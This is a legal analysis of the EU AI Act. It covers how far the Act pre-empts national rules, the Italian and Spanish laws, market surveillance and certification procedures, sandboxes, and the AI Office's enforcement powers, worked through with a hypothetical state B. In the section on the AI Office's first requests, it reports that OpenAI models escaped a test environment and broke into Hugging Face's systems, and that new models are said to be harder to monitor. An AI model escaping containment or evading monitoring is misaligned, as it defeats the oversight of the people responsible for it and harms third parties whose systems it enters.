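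However, the bar on national restrictions appears only in the AI Act's recitals, which the CJEU uses to interpret a law but does not treat as binding in themselves. The EU's medical devices regulation has an article forbidding states to restrict devices that meet its requirements, but the AI Act has no equivalent. This weakens the broad view but does not defeat it, because the Court also considers a law's purpose when deciding how much room it leaves for national rules.

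Recital 9 points towards a narrower reading. It preserves national laws that limit the use of certain AI systems if those laws fall outside the Act's scope or pursue legitimate aims other than the Act's. Its examples are labour law and the protection of minors, "insofar as they are not specific to AI systems".

The condition about aims is hard to apply. The Act is meant to protect health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, and few public interests fall outside that list, so the exemption, taken literally, would cover almost nothing. Yet the drafters named the protection of minors as an example of an aim that qualifies, although the Act itself forbids exploiting people's vulnerability due to age. A more workable test is whether the national law singles out AI. Speed limits and discrimination law do not, even though they apply to driverless cars and ranking tools.

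Italian scholars have debated the same point. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, cites her colleague M. Inglese, who thinks the legislature wanted to move beyond the rigid choice between minimum and maximum harmonisation. She agrees that the Act leaves states too much room to count as maximum harmonisation in the strict sense. But she rejects the argument that the Act does not cover a sector such as healthcare merely because it has few detailed rules for that sector. The Act applies to every sector it does not expressly exclude.

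Member states also keep some of their criminal law powers. The Act now bans AI that generates non-consensual intimate images, but the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that states may still prosecute the same conduct under criminal law, and that victims keep their national remedies for violations of privacy and dignity. B can therefore punish a person who makes or publishes such an image. It could not use the same argument to make selling a lawful chatbot a crime, because that would amount to banning the product.

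Taken together, the texts support broad pre-emption of national rules on how developers must design, test or sell AI systems. They give much less support for pre-empting general laws that happen to affect AI, or rules on how organisations use AI.

### Powers that states keep

The Act and the Treaty reserve several powers to member states.

| Subject | Provision | What a state may do |
|---|---|---|
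| Workers | AI Act, Article 2(11) | Protect workers better when employers use AI, by law or by allowing collective agreements |
| National security and defence | AI Act, Article 2(3) | Set its own rules for systems used exclusively for these purposes |
| Live biometric identification by police | AI Act, Article 5(5) | Keep the Act's ban in full, or allow some or all of the listed exceptions |
| Biometric identification from recordings | AI Act, Article 26(10) | Adopt stricter limits |
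| Organisations that use high-risk AI | AI Act, Article 26(3) | Hold them to their other duties under national law |
| AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery | AI Act, Article 60a | Allow tests in real conditions under a national framework |
| Penalties | AI Act, Article 99 | Set fines and other sanctions within the Act's limits |
| Stricter rules than the Act's | TFEU, Article 114(4) and (5) | Ask the Commission for approval |

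Article 5 bans police from using biometrics to identify people live in public places, for example by running street camera footage through face recognition. It has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Police can use an exception only if their country has passed a law allowing it, so a state that passes no law keeps the full ban. One state can allow every exception while its neighbour allows none, and the first state's police gain no powers in the second. Each government also decides what its own national security services may use.

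The Treaty procedure for stricter rules is open to any state but hard to use. After the EU has harmonised a subject, a state can seek to keep an existing law on the grounds listed in Article 36 TFEU, which include public health and public security, or to protect the environment or the working environment. In 2003 the CJEU partly sided with Denmark, which wanted to keep stricter limits on nitrites in food. The Court held that a state keeping an old rule may rely on its own assessment of the risk and does not need new scientific evidence.

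The conditions for a new law are much tighter. The state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state that arose after the EU measure. Upper Austria tried to ban genetically modified crops, but the Commission rejected the plan in 2003 because the province had not shown that its ecosystems were unusual. The CJEU upheld the decision in 2007.

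The Commission has six months to decide, and its silence counts as approval. It can take up to six more months if the matter is complex and poses no danger to human health. It must reject a law that is a disguised trade barrier, and if it approves one, it must consider whether to change the EU rule for everyone. A state with a specific public health problem can also ask the Commission to propose new EU measures. If a state misuses these powers, the Commission or another state can take it straight to the CJEU. Article 114(10) provides for safeguard clauses in EU laws, which let states act provisionally against a dangerous product. The AI Act's market surveillance rules contain a procedure of this kind.

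This would not help B much. Its ban on dependence-forming chatbots would be a new law, and consumers' mental health is not part of the environment or the working environment. Discrimination against job applicants would also be hard to fit under those grounds, and it isn't specific to B.

### Italy's AI law and Spain's algorithm rule

Italy was the first member state to adopt a comprehensive national AI law, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025). Law 132/2025 took effect on 10 October 2025, after a dispute with the Commission that shows how the Commission interprets the Act.

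A 2015 EU directive requires governments to send the Commission drafts of technical rules on products and online services, and normally to wait at least three months before adopting them. The CJEU ruled in 1996 that national courts may not enforce a technical rule against a company if the state failed to notify the Commission of it. Italy notified the Commission of its AI bill on 2 August 2024, the day after the Act entered into force.

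The Commission replied in November with a long list of objections, which Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* summarises. Italy wanted broadcasters to mark AI-generated content with the letters "IA", although the Act already had disclosure duties. Its bill defined AI models differently from the Act and would have required doctors to tell patients about the benefits of an AI system and the logic of its decisions. The bill also restricted the use of AI by lawyers and other professionals, even where the system was not high-risk, and the Commission asked Italy to remove that restriction.

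According to Agrati's *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (2025), the Senate then deleted the broadcasting article, adopted the EU definitions and reduced the doctors' duty to informing patients that AI is in use. It also replaced a list of permitted uses of AI in court with a rule that judges themselves must make every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence. The final law states that it adds no obligations beyond the EU's, according to the Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio's *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull’intelligenza artificiale*.

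The law kept the limit on professionals but softened its wording. Under Article 13, reproduced by Finanza e Fisco, professionals may use AI only for supporting tasks, human work must predominate, and they must tell clients in plain language which systems they use. These requirements are hard to reconcile with the statement that the law adds no obligations. The best defence of Article 13 is that it regulates how a lawyer practises and imposes no duties on the company that developed the software.

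The AI Act might pre-empt two other Italian provisions. Italy made it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm someone by distributing a deepfake of them without their consent. This provision targets the person who distributes the deepfake, so it has a good chance of surviving. Italy also requires parental consent before children under 14 may access AI technologies. This rule is specific to AI, so it does not meet the condition in Recital 9. Italy can point to the GDPR, which lets states set the age at which children can consent to online data processing, but that power covers the child's data, not access to the product.

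Burelli considers the law largely superfluous and suspects its purpose was political. Agrati worries more about its effects. She expects Italian officials to apply the national text first, even where it departs from the Act, and in July 2025 she still thought the Commission might bring infringement proceedings. The episode is evidence that the Commission takes the broad view of pre-emption. It is weaker evidence of what the CJEU would decide, because Italy gave way on most points before any court could rule, and the Commission's opinion does not bind judges.

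Spain's rule is narrower and older. A 2021 law, best known for turning food-delivery couriers into employees, gives works councils the right to know the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. It explicitly covers AI and would apply to an employer that uses the ranking tool.

Whether the rule is safe depends on Article 2(11) of the Act, which lets states keep or introduce laws "more favourable to workers in terms of protecting their rights" when employers use AI, as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Spanish law firm Garrigues reads this exception narrowly, as not covering the AI systems themselves, the information employers must give workers, or collective and trade union rights. On that reading, states could strengthen workers' ability to respond to the consequences of AI but could not require more disclosure about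 it.

That reading, which would put Spain's rule in doubt, is probably too narrow. Recital 9 leaves national labour law on relations between employers and workers intact, and another recital preserves employers' duties under national law to inform and consult workers' representatives about AI. Garrigues's warning about trade secrets is more convincing. A works council may be entitled to know which criteria a tool applies but not to see its source code.

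### A public authority can choose not to use AI

Governments buy AI systems as well as regulate them, and Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, argues that this gives them a power the Act does not limit. He separates the duties of providers from those of deployers. Providers need one set of requirements to sell across the EU, so the Act sets both the minimum and the maximum that can be required of them. But no one has to use an AI system just because it can lawfully be sold.

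Gill-Pedro's main example is Article 27, which requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. He regards this duty as a minimum. A town council could assess an ordinary spam filter, even though the Act does not require it to, if it feared that the filter would discard emails from people in a mental health crisis. After an assessment, it could also decide not to use a system.

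Gill-Pedro argues that an authority's decision not to deploy AI falls outside EU free movement law, even though Recital 1 of the AI Act forbids national restrictions on the "use" of AI. He compares such a decision to the French ban on reselling goods at a loss in *Keck* (1993). In that case, the CJEU held that rules on how shops sell goods, as opposed to rules on the goods themselves, do not restrict trade if they affect domestic and imported goods equally. On this reasoning, a developer could not challenge the authority's decision under the Treaty freedoms or the EU right to conduct a business.

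The comparison is imperfect because *Keck* was about laws that bind sellers of goods, and the Court declined to extend it to the services in *Alpine Investments*. Gill-Pedro makes the simpler and better argument that an authority deciding what to buy is behaving as a consumer. He notes that if a Swedish university serves more vegetarian meals, meat producers have no right to object, even though they lose sales.

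He accepts that the choice must not favour domestic suppliers or amount to a complete ban on an AI system, and that the argument may fail if authorities across a country coordinate their refusals in a way that closes the market.

An authority that decides to buy is also less free in choosing among suppliers. In 1988 the CJEU ruled against Ireland because a public water contract in Dundalk required pipes certified to an Irish standard, without accepting equivalents. Italy's AI bill raised a similar problem by directing public bodies to prefer suppliers that kept critical data in data centres on Italian soil. After the Commission objected, parliament changed "critical" to "strategic" and made the preference optional. Agrati still considers it unjustified favouritism, with good reason, since a data centre's location is a poor guide to its security. Some members of parliament had proposed accepting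 data centres anywhere in the EU, which would have removed the discrimination between member states.

### Before the high-risk duties apply

The AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act's prohibitions, the GDPR and discrimination law already apply. But no EU rule yet requires the developer of the ranking tool to meet the Act's standards for data quality or human oversight.

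B could argue that it may fill this gap, since a national rule can't conflict with duties that do not yet apply. The developer would reply that the EU exercised its power when it adopted the Act in 2024, and that choosing a later date for these duties was part of exercising that power. The reasons for the delay support the developer. The European Parliament and Council wanted to spare companies the extra cost of complying before standards were ready, and a national copy of the same duties would bring that cost back.

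The CJEU held in 1997 that while states are preparing to apply a directive, they may not adopt measures that seriously compromise its goal. A court could apply the same principle to a regulation with delayed dates, so an interim law aimed at developers would be risky. It would also be short-lived. If B drafted one in December 2026 and notified it to the Commission, it could hardly take effect before spring 2027, and any rule that conflicted with the Act would have to give way in December 2027. Laws protecting workers are safer because Article 2(11) has applied since February 2025 and has no end date.

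The delay also comes with a lasting exemption. A provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

The first sale can take place in any member state. Even if B had a valid interim rule that kept the ranking tool off its market, the developer could sell one copy in A in November 2027 and secure the exemption for the whole EU. This is one of the few places where the Act gives a sale in the least demanding market effect across the EU. The exemption lasts until the developer makes a significant change to the product, so a company that replaces the underlying model every few months may soon lose it, while one that leaves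 an old tool alone could keep it for years.

### What state B could do about the two products

B's ban on dependence-forming chatbots would probably have survived a challenge under Article 56 TFEU, but the Act makes it much more vulnerable. The ban singles out AI, regulates the design of a product, and protects health, which is one of the Act's own aims. B would have a better chance with a law against manipulative design in all digital services, including games, dating apps and social media. It should base that law on health, because an EU directive already fully harmonises the rules on unfair commercial practices that harm consumers' economic interests. B would still have to follow the E-Commerce Directive's procedure to enforce the law against a company established in A.

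B has more options with the ranking tool, but it can't ban the sale of a tool that complies with the Act or require the developer to pass an outside audit first. The Act lets developers of recruitment tools check their own compliance, and an extra audit would be the kind of national product requirement the Act was meant to prevent.

Whether a state could ban employers from using the tool is less clear. Article 2(11) sets no limit on how far a state may go in protecting workers. The developer would answer that the right to sell a product means little if nobody may use it, and that courts interpret exceptions narrowly. It could also argue that applicants are not yet workers, but that argument is weak. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on emotion recognition extend the workplace ban to job candidates, and it would be odd to give "workers" a much narrower meaning in Article 2(11). Even so, a ban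 on ranking applicants by particular criteria, such as voice or accent, would be easier to defend than a ban on every ranking tool.

Requiring a human decision is B's safest option. The GDPR already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an employer that interviews only the ten applicants the tool ranks highest. Article 88 of the GDPR also lets states adopt more specific rules on personal data in recruitment, and the AI Act does not change the GDPR. B could therefore require a recruiter to review each rejected application and record the reasons. It should impose that duty on employers, without telling the developer how to build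 the tool.

B might try to get its audit the same way, by requiring employers to commission one before they use the tool. EU discrimination law would help, since its directives set minimum standards and let states protect equal treatment more strongly. An audit of an employer's own hiring results would fit that approach well. But if every employer had to obtain a certificate for the software itself, a court could treat the duty as, in effect, a product requirement.

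B's ministries can also decide to buy no ranking tool and have staff read the applications. They have less freedom once they publish a tender. In *Medipac* (2007), a Greek hospital asked for surgical sutures with the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, and then rejected a compliant brand as unsafe. The CJEU held that the hospital could not reject the sutures on its own and had to leave the safety question to the EU procedure for dangerous products. High-risk AI systems will carry the same marking, so a ministry that doubts the ranking tool would do better to decide against it before publishing a tender.

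## Who enforces the AI Act, and where a lenient authority still matters

No official has to examine the applicant-ranking tool before it goes on sale, although its CE marking may look like official approval. The AI Act relies on the developer to check its own product and on national authorities to find problems afterwards. Most products have no lead authority like the one the GDPR provides. Any member state's authority can act against an AI system on its own market, so state B depends less on state A than in a data protection case.

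### From development to a complaint in state B

Suppose a developer in A completes the tool in 2028, once the high-risk requirements apply. The developer first has to classify it. Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but Article 6(3), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. A system might qualify because it only performs a narrow procedural task, for example, or prepares material for a human assessment. Software that finds duplicate applications would probably be exempt, but the ranking tool would not, because scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

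No authority approves the classification in advance. Under Article 6(4), a developer that claims the exemption must write down its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to any national authority that asks. A developer could abuse this by describing its ranking tool as a sorting aid, and A's authority might never ask for the reasons. But B's authority can also ask for them, and under Article 80 it can reclassify the tool, order the developer to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules.

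A developer that accepts the high-risk label then follows a procedure called internal control:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It compares its technical documentation with the rules on risk, data, logging and human oversight, and confirms that it built the tool as documented.
3. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE marking.
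4. It registers the tool in the EU database and can then sell it in all 27 member states.

An employer in B must tell applicants if it uses the tool. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. She can also complain to B's market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on the market. The authority must take her complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision on it. She will rarely know how the tool ranked her against other applicants, so the authority may need many complaints, or the employer's hiring figures, before it can see a pattern.

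### Why most high-risk systems need no outside certifier

Under many EU product laws, a manufacturer must obtain a certificate from a notified body, a private or public certifier that one member state designates and whose certificates are valid throughout the EU. Article 43 of the AI Act requires such a certificate for few of the uses in Annex III. Developers of AI for recruitment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts assess their own systems, unless the system is also biometric. According to the Act's preamble, certifiers had experience with product safety but these risks were of a different kind, so legislators limited outside certification "at least in an initial phase".

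A developer that assesses its own tool doesn't need a certifier, so it can't shop for a lenient one. This removes one way for a permissive state to influence what reaches B, but it does not make the tool safer. A developer wants its product to pass, wherever the developer is based, and a mistake can go unnoticed until the tool has ranked thousands of people.

B wanted an outside audit before any employer used the tool, but B alone probably cannot require the developer to get one. However, Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside certification to the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified certifiers. Evidence from B of faulty self-assessments could support such a change, which would also apply in A.

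Biometric systems are the only systems in Annex III that may need outside certification. Their developers can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied the EU's official technical standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need certification from a notified body and may choose any in the EU. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, however, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so the developer cannot choose one.

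AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts follows the sector's certification rules, which often require assessment by a notified body. Cars, aircraft and, since the AI Omnibus, machinery fall almost entirely under their own sectors' laws.

### What B's authority can do about the tool

B's authority must evaluate the tool under Article 79 if it has sufficient reason to think the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It can demand the developer's documentation, training data and test data. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model and the authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

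If the authority finds that the training data contained too few women over 50 and that the tool ranks them too low, it must order the developer to correct, withdraw or recall the tool. If the developer does not do enough in time, the authority must restrict or ban the tool in B and notify the Commission and the other member states. Osborne Clarke gives the following time limits for the procedure.

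| Stage | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes corrective action | Period set by B's authority, at most 15 working days | The same |
| Another state's authority or the Commission objects to B's restriction | Within 3 months of B's notification | Within 30 days |
| Commission decides, if there was an objection | Within 6 months of B's notification | Within 60 days |

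The evaluation has no deadline and may be the longest step. If nobody objects to the restriction, the law treats it as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate measures on their own markets. If A objects, B's restriction stays in place while the Commission consults B's authority and the developer and then decides. If the Commission upholds the restriction, every member state, including A, must restrict the tool. If it rejects the restriction, B must withdraw it.

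B's findings can affect other countries even before the Commission decides. The developer must correct every copy of the tool it has made available across the EU, not only in B. Under the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019, once one authority decides that a product breaks the rules, the others must presume that it does unless they conclude otherwise after their own investigation. No matching presumption exists in the developer's favour, so B's authority can still open a case after A's has examined the tool and found nothing wrong. In law, an active and strict authority therefore has more influence on the rest of the bloc than a lenient one.

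The Commission's deadline matters because an earlier safeguard procedure had no fixed deadline. In 1998 Germany notified the Commission that it had banned an asthma inhaler. The Commission never issued a decision, and in 2015 the CJEU held that it should have. The AI Act does not specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline, but B's restriction would presumably stay in force. The danger is greater for applicants in other countries, who might wait much longer than six months for protection.

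B can act even if the tool meets all the Act's requirements. Suppose it gives low scores to people with career breaks, and most of those people in B are women. Under Article 82, B's authority can consult the national equality body, find that a compliant high-risk system still poses a risk, and require the developer to remove the risk throughout the EU. The Commission must then decide "without undue delay" whether the measure is justified, but it has no fixed deadline.

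Article 83 covers simpler failures, such as a missing CE marking, declaration or registration. If the developer does not fix the failure, the authority can take the product off the market without a Commission decision.

B could not use Article 82 against the companion chatbot, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system. It could use Article 79 if it had evidence that the app illegally manipulated users or exploited their vulnerability. The shorter time limits for prohibited practices would then apply. But B would have to prove a breach of the common rule, including the significant harm it requires, and showing that many adults are emotionally dependent on the app would not be enough.

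### Where B still needs A's cooperation

Under Article 79, B's authority can open the case itself and keep the tool off its market unless the Commission overrules it. Under the GDPR, it would usually have to wait for a draft decision from A's authority. A lenient authority in A can object, but it cannot settle the case or keep it from being examined.

B's inspectors have no powers in A, however. If the developer keeps its records in A and refuses to cooperate, B needs help from A's authority to search the premises or secure evidence. B can still ban the tool in its own territory if the available evidence is good enough. A fine may be harder to collect if the company has no assets in B, as the gambling cases showed with court judgments.

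Authorities also have to know there is a problem. A's authority is close to the developer and may hear from the developer's employees, while B's sees only the product and its effects. Osborne Clarke's text of the Act lets several authorities investigate jointly if a high-risk system presents a serious risk in two or more member states. A small authority in B could use a joint investigation to share the cost and borrow expertise, but only if other authorities thought the case was worth their time.

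### Breast implants and the choice of a certifier

A developer whose product needs a notified body can choose one in any member state or, under some trade agreements, outside the EU. This freedom to choose has caused problems with medical devices.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, to check its quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had given the implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Germany's supervision of a certifier therefore affected patients in many countries that had no control over it.

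A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2017 the CJEU held that the law then in force gave a notified body no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. The court also held that a notified body had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

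The PIP case is poor evidence that manufacturers shop for lenient certifiers, though it is often cited as proof. Nothing suggests that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland because it was lax, and a stricter certifier that relied on documents and announced visits could also have missed the fraud. A 2012 undercover investigation by the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* is better evidence. Their reporters invented a hip implant with the flaws of a model that its maker had recalled, then found a certifier in Slovakia willing to approve the design. This showed that a manufacturer could find a lenient certifier by looking for one, but one investigation cannot establish how common this was.

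In 2013, teams from the Commission and several member states began jointly assessing the bodies that certify medical devices, and some certifiers lost or gave up their authorisation. A 2017 regulation made the joint assessments permanent and required surprise audits of manufacturers at least once every five years. The stricter system then had too few certifiers, and the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 and 2028.

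The AI Act adopts some of these lessons:

- Other member states and the Commission can object before a newly designated certifier starts work. They have two weeks if the certifier has formal accreditation and two months if it doesn't.
- The Commission can investigate a certifier's competence and suspend or withdraw its designation if the responsible state does not act.
- A developer that applies to a certifier must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another.
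- Certifiers must tell one another about the approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn.

These rules make it hard for a developer to take a rejected system to another country without anyone noticing. They do less to stop a developer from asking around informally and applying first to the certifier with the best reputation for speed. The Act requires regular audits but not surprise ones, and it does not make joint assessment the general rule for AI certifiers. Medical device certifiers are an exception, because the AI Omnibus links their designation for AI to the existing procedure for their sector.

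PIP changed the gel without telling its certifier, and an AI developer can change its product more easily, by sending out an update. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but the developer is the first to judge whether a change is substantial. Certificates can last four years for biometric systems and five years for AI in regulated products. During that time, B's authority can examine a certified system and restrict it under Article 79 or the sector's equivalent procedure, so a certificate from a lenient body lets a product into B's market but doesn't guarantee that it can stay there.

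### What a sandbox result is worth abroad

An AI regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a developer tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The AI Omnibus gave each member state until 2 August 2027 to have at least one running, alone or with other countries. The European Parliament and Council also allowed the AI Office to run one for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

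A developer that completes the programme receives written proof and an exit report. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take these documents "positively into account" to speed up the assessment of the product. The Act also requires the Commission's detailed rules to ensure that participation has the same legal effects throughout the EU. This is a form of mutual recognition, which the Act mostly avoids elsewhere.

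Suppose A's sandbox tested the ranking tool for discrimination by sex but not by age or ethnic origin. B's authority would have to give the exit report some weight and might save time by not repeating the test for sex discrimination. It could still check for discrimination by age or ethnic origin, because the report does not certify that the tool complies.

A sandbox protects the developer more strongly against fines. If the developer follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, "the authorities" may not fine it for breaking the AI Act. The wording does not limit this ban to the authority that ran the sandbox, and the rule on equal legal effects suggests that B's authority has to respect it too. Poor guidance from A could therefore prevent B from fining the developer for what it did in the sandbox. It is less clear whether the protection also covers later sales of a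 product built on that guidance. Either way, B could still order the developer to correct the tool, and people it harmed could claim compensation.

Another exception applies only within the territory of the state that grants it. For exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life, an authority may temporarily allow a high-risk system onto its market before the formal assessment is complete, if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. Other states have 15 days to object, and the Commission can make the authority withdraw the authorisation.

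### Fines, staff and missing authorities

Member states write their own penalty rules within the Act's limits. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000 over a faulty ranking tool in any member state. The Act sets no minimum fine. Each state also decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

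These differences give a developer some reason to prefer A, but it cannot avoid B's penalties by moving there. B itself can also order the developer's product withdrawn from the market, which is often a greater threat than the penalties.

Governments have also chosen different kinds of authority. Spain created a dedicated AI agency, while Italy gave market surveillance to its national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister's office. The Act requires authorities to have adequate staff and money but doesn't specify how much. According to *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026), more than half of the national AI laws and bills proposed since 2021 apply the AI Act, and enforcement is now a bigger test of the single market than differences in national rules. That fits the law as written, which gives states little room to write their own product rules but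 wide discretion over how actively they apply the common ones.

Many governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to designate their authorities and a single point of contact. In the latest count, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The count comes from a European Parliament briefing, as reported by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from a Chinese business news outlet. It is now nine months old. It also probably overstates the problem, because a government can choose its authorities before it completes the notification.

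The Danish government had not decided which authorities would supervise the Act's transparency rules when they took effect on 2 August 2026. A bill to settle this had lapsed when the country held an election in March. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) quotes the chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, who warned that people who find an unlabelled deepfake have no real way to complain. Danish industry was also unhappy, because companies had to follow the rules without an authority to advise them.

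A missing authority mainly harms people in the country that lacks it. If country A has no authority, country B's authority can still investigate a tool from A. But if B has no authority, job applicants there depend on another country to notice the problem and restrict the tool. B also needs a contact point to send the AI Office a formal request about a system that the Office supervises.

The slowest governments have also affected the rest of the bloc, because their delays contributed to the postponement of the high-risk requirements. The postponement applies equally in countries that were ready on time. Many governments were late, and together they had this effect without needing to lower any standard.

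### Which systems only the AI Office supervises

For some AI systems, B's authority has lost the power to act against the developer. Since the AI Omnibus amended Article 75, the AI Office alone enforces the Act for:

- a system built on a general-purpose AI model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system;
- a system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

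The rule for systems built on a company's own model has exceptions, mainly because specialised national supervisors already exist:

- AI related to products in Annex I, such as medical devices, machinery and cars;
- AI used in critical infrastructure, for example to manage road traffic or the supply of electricity;
- systems provided by police and border authorities;
- systems provided by banks and other regulated financial institutions, if they are directly connected with financial services;
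- AI used in the administration of justice.

The exceptions do not apply to AI on the largest platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI that the EU's own institutions use.

A small developer usually builds a ranking tool on a model rented from another company, and B's authority keeps all its Article 79 powers over such a tool. If the company that trained the model sells its own ranking tool, only the AI Office can enforce the Act against it, even though the two products might look identical to an applicant. Supervision of companion chatbots also depends on whose model they run on and whether they are part of a very large platform. ChatGPT falls under the Office on both grounds, because it runs on OpenAI's own model and, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports, the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine.

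The Office has exclusive power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. National authorities supervise other deployers. An employer in B that uses a ranking tool from OpenAI or Google would answer to B's authority for its own duties, such as human oversight and informing applicants. B's authority could act against an employer that let the tool decide alone, but it could not order the developer to retrain the tool.

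If B's authority suspects the developer of a breach, it can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. It must name the company, describe the facts and explain which provisions it thinks the company has broken. The Office has to take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, but it need only say whether it intends to use its powers or why it does not. If it opens a case, it has no deadline to finish. Under Article 79, by contrast, B's authority could have evaluated the tool and banned it from B in that time.

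The Office can search business premises, order a company to preserve data and give access to its systems, and make a company's promises legally binding. It can impose fines up to the Act's limits, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that disobeys. Only the EU courts can review the legality of the Office's decisions. A national court may have to authorise a search, but it may not question whether the investigation is necessary. TikTok asked an Irish court to suspend an order, but a company cannot ask a court in its home state to suspend one from the Office.

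The AI Omnibus also changed certification for these systems. If one needs an outside assessment, the developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a certifier, known as a notified body. The certifier acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the certifier does the work badly. The developer can't choose the certifier, as it could under the rest of the Act, but still pays it directly, so some conflict of interest remains. The change will matter mainly for biometric systems, because few other systems under the Office need an outside certificate.

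### The AI Office's staff and its first requests

The Commission already had exclusive responsibility for general-purpose models themselves, but could not enforce the rules on them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that would evaluate the most advanced models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late September the AI safety unit had about 40, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Uuk summarises.

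The AI Office as a whole is larger, and national authorities can inspect premises or lend experts on its behalf. But the Office now has to supervise the leading models, many of the products built on them and the AI in the largest platforms. Ireland's data protection authority, whose work is similarly concentrated, has about seven times as many staff as the AI safety unit. Eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase the enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The AI Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations. It also lets the Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but only after it has found a breach.

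The Commission sent its first requests for information under the new powers in August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

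Those requests show that the Office is using its powers, but asking questions is the least demanding of them. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, have urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the Office to be able to verify what companies report about their own models. A small staff can send a questionnaire to two companies, but checking the answers takes engineers, computing power and access to the models.

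One of the incidents also exposed a limit in the law. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how far the Commission could act. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. The Office has since opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on a model, and reports from whistleblowers. These could give it earlier warning, but more staff alone would not close a gap in the Act's scope.

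### For and against central supervision

The best reason for having the AI Office supervise these systems is that no single government can shield its own AI companies from the Office, which is responsible for the whole EU market. The Office can also examine a model and the product built on it together, while a national authority would have to ask the Office for information about the model. Few member states could hire enough specialists to test the most advanced systems, and 27 national teams would compete for the same people.

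Critics can reply that central supervision moves the possible bottleneck from a national authority to the AI Office. When Ireland's data protection authority is slow, other authorities can take urgent measures on their own territory, but Article 75 gives B's authority no comparable power over the developer if the AI Office is slow. B can still use data protection law, or the exception in the E-Commerce Directive where it applies, but neither was written for checking whether a ranking tool meets the AI Act.

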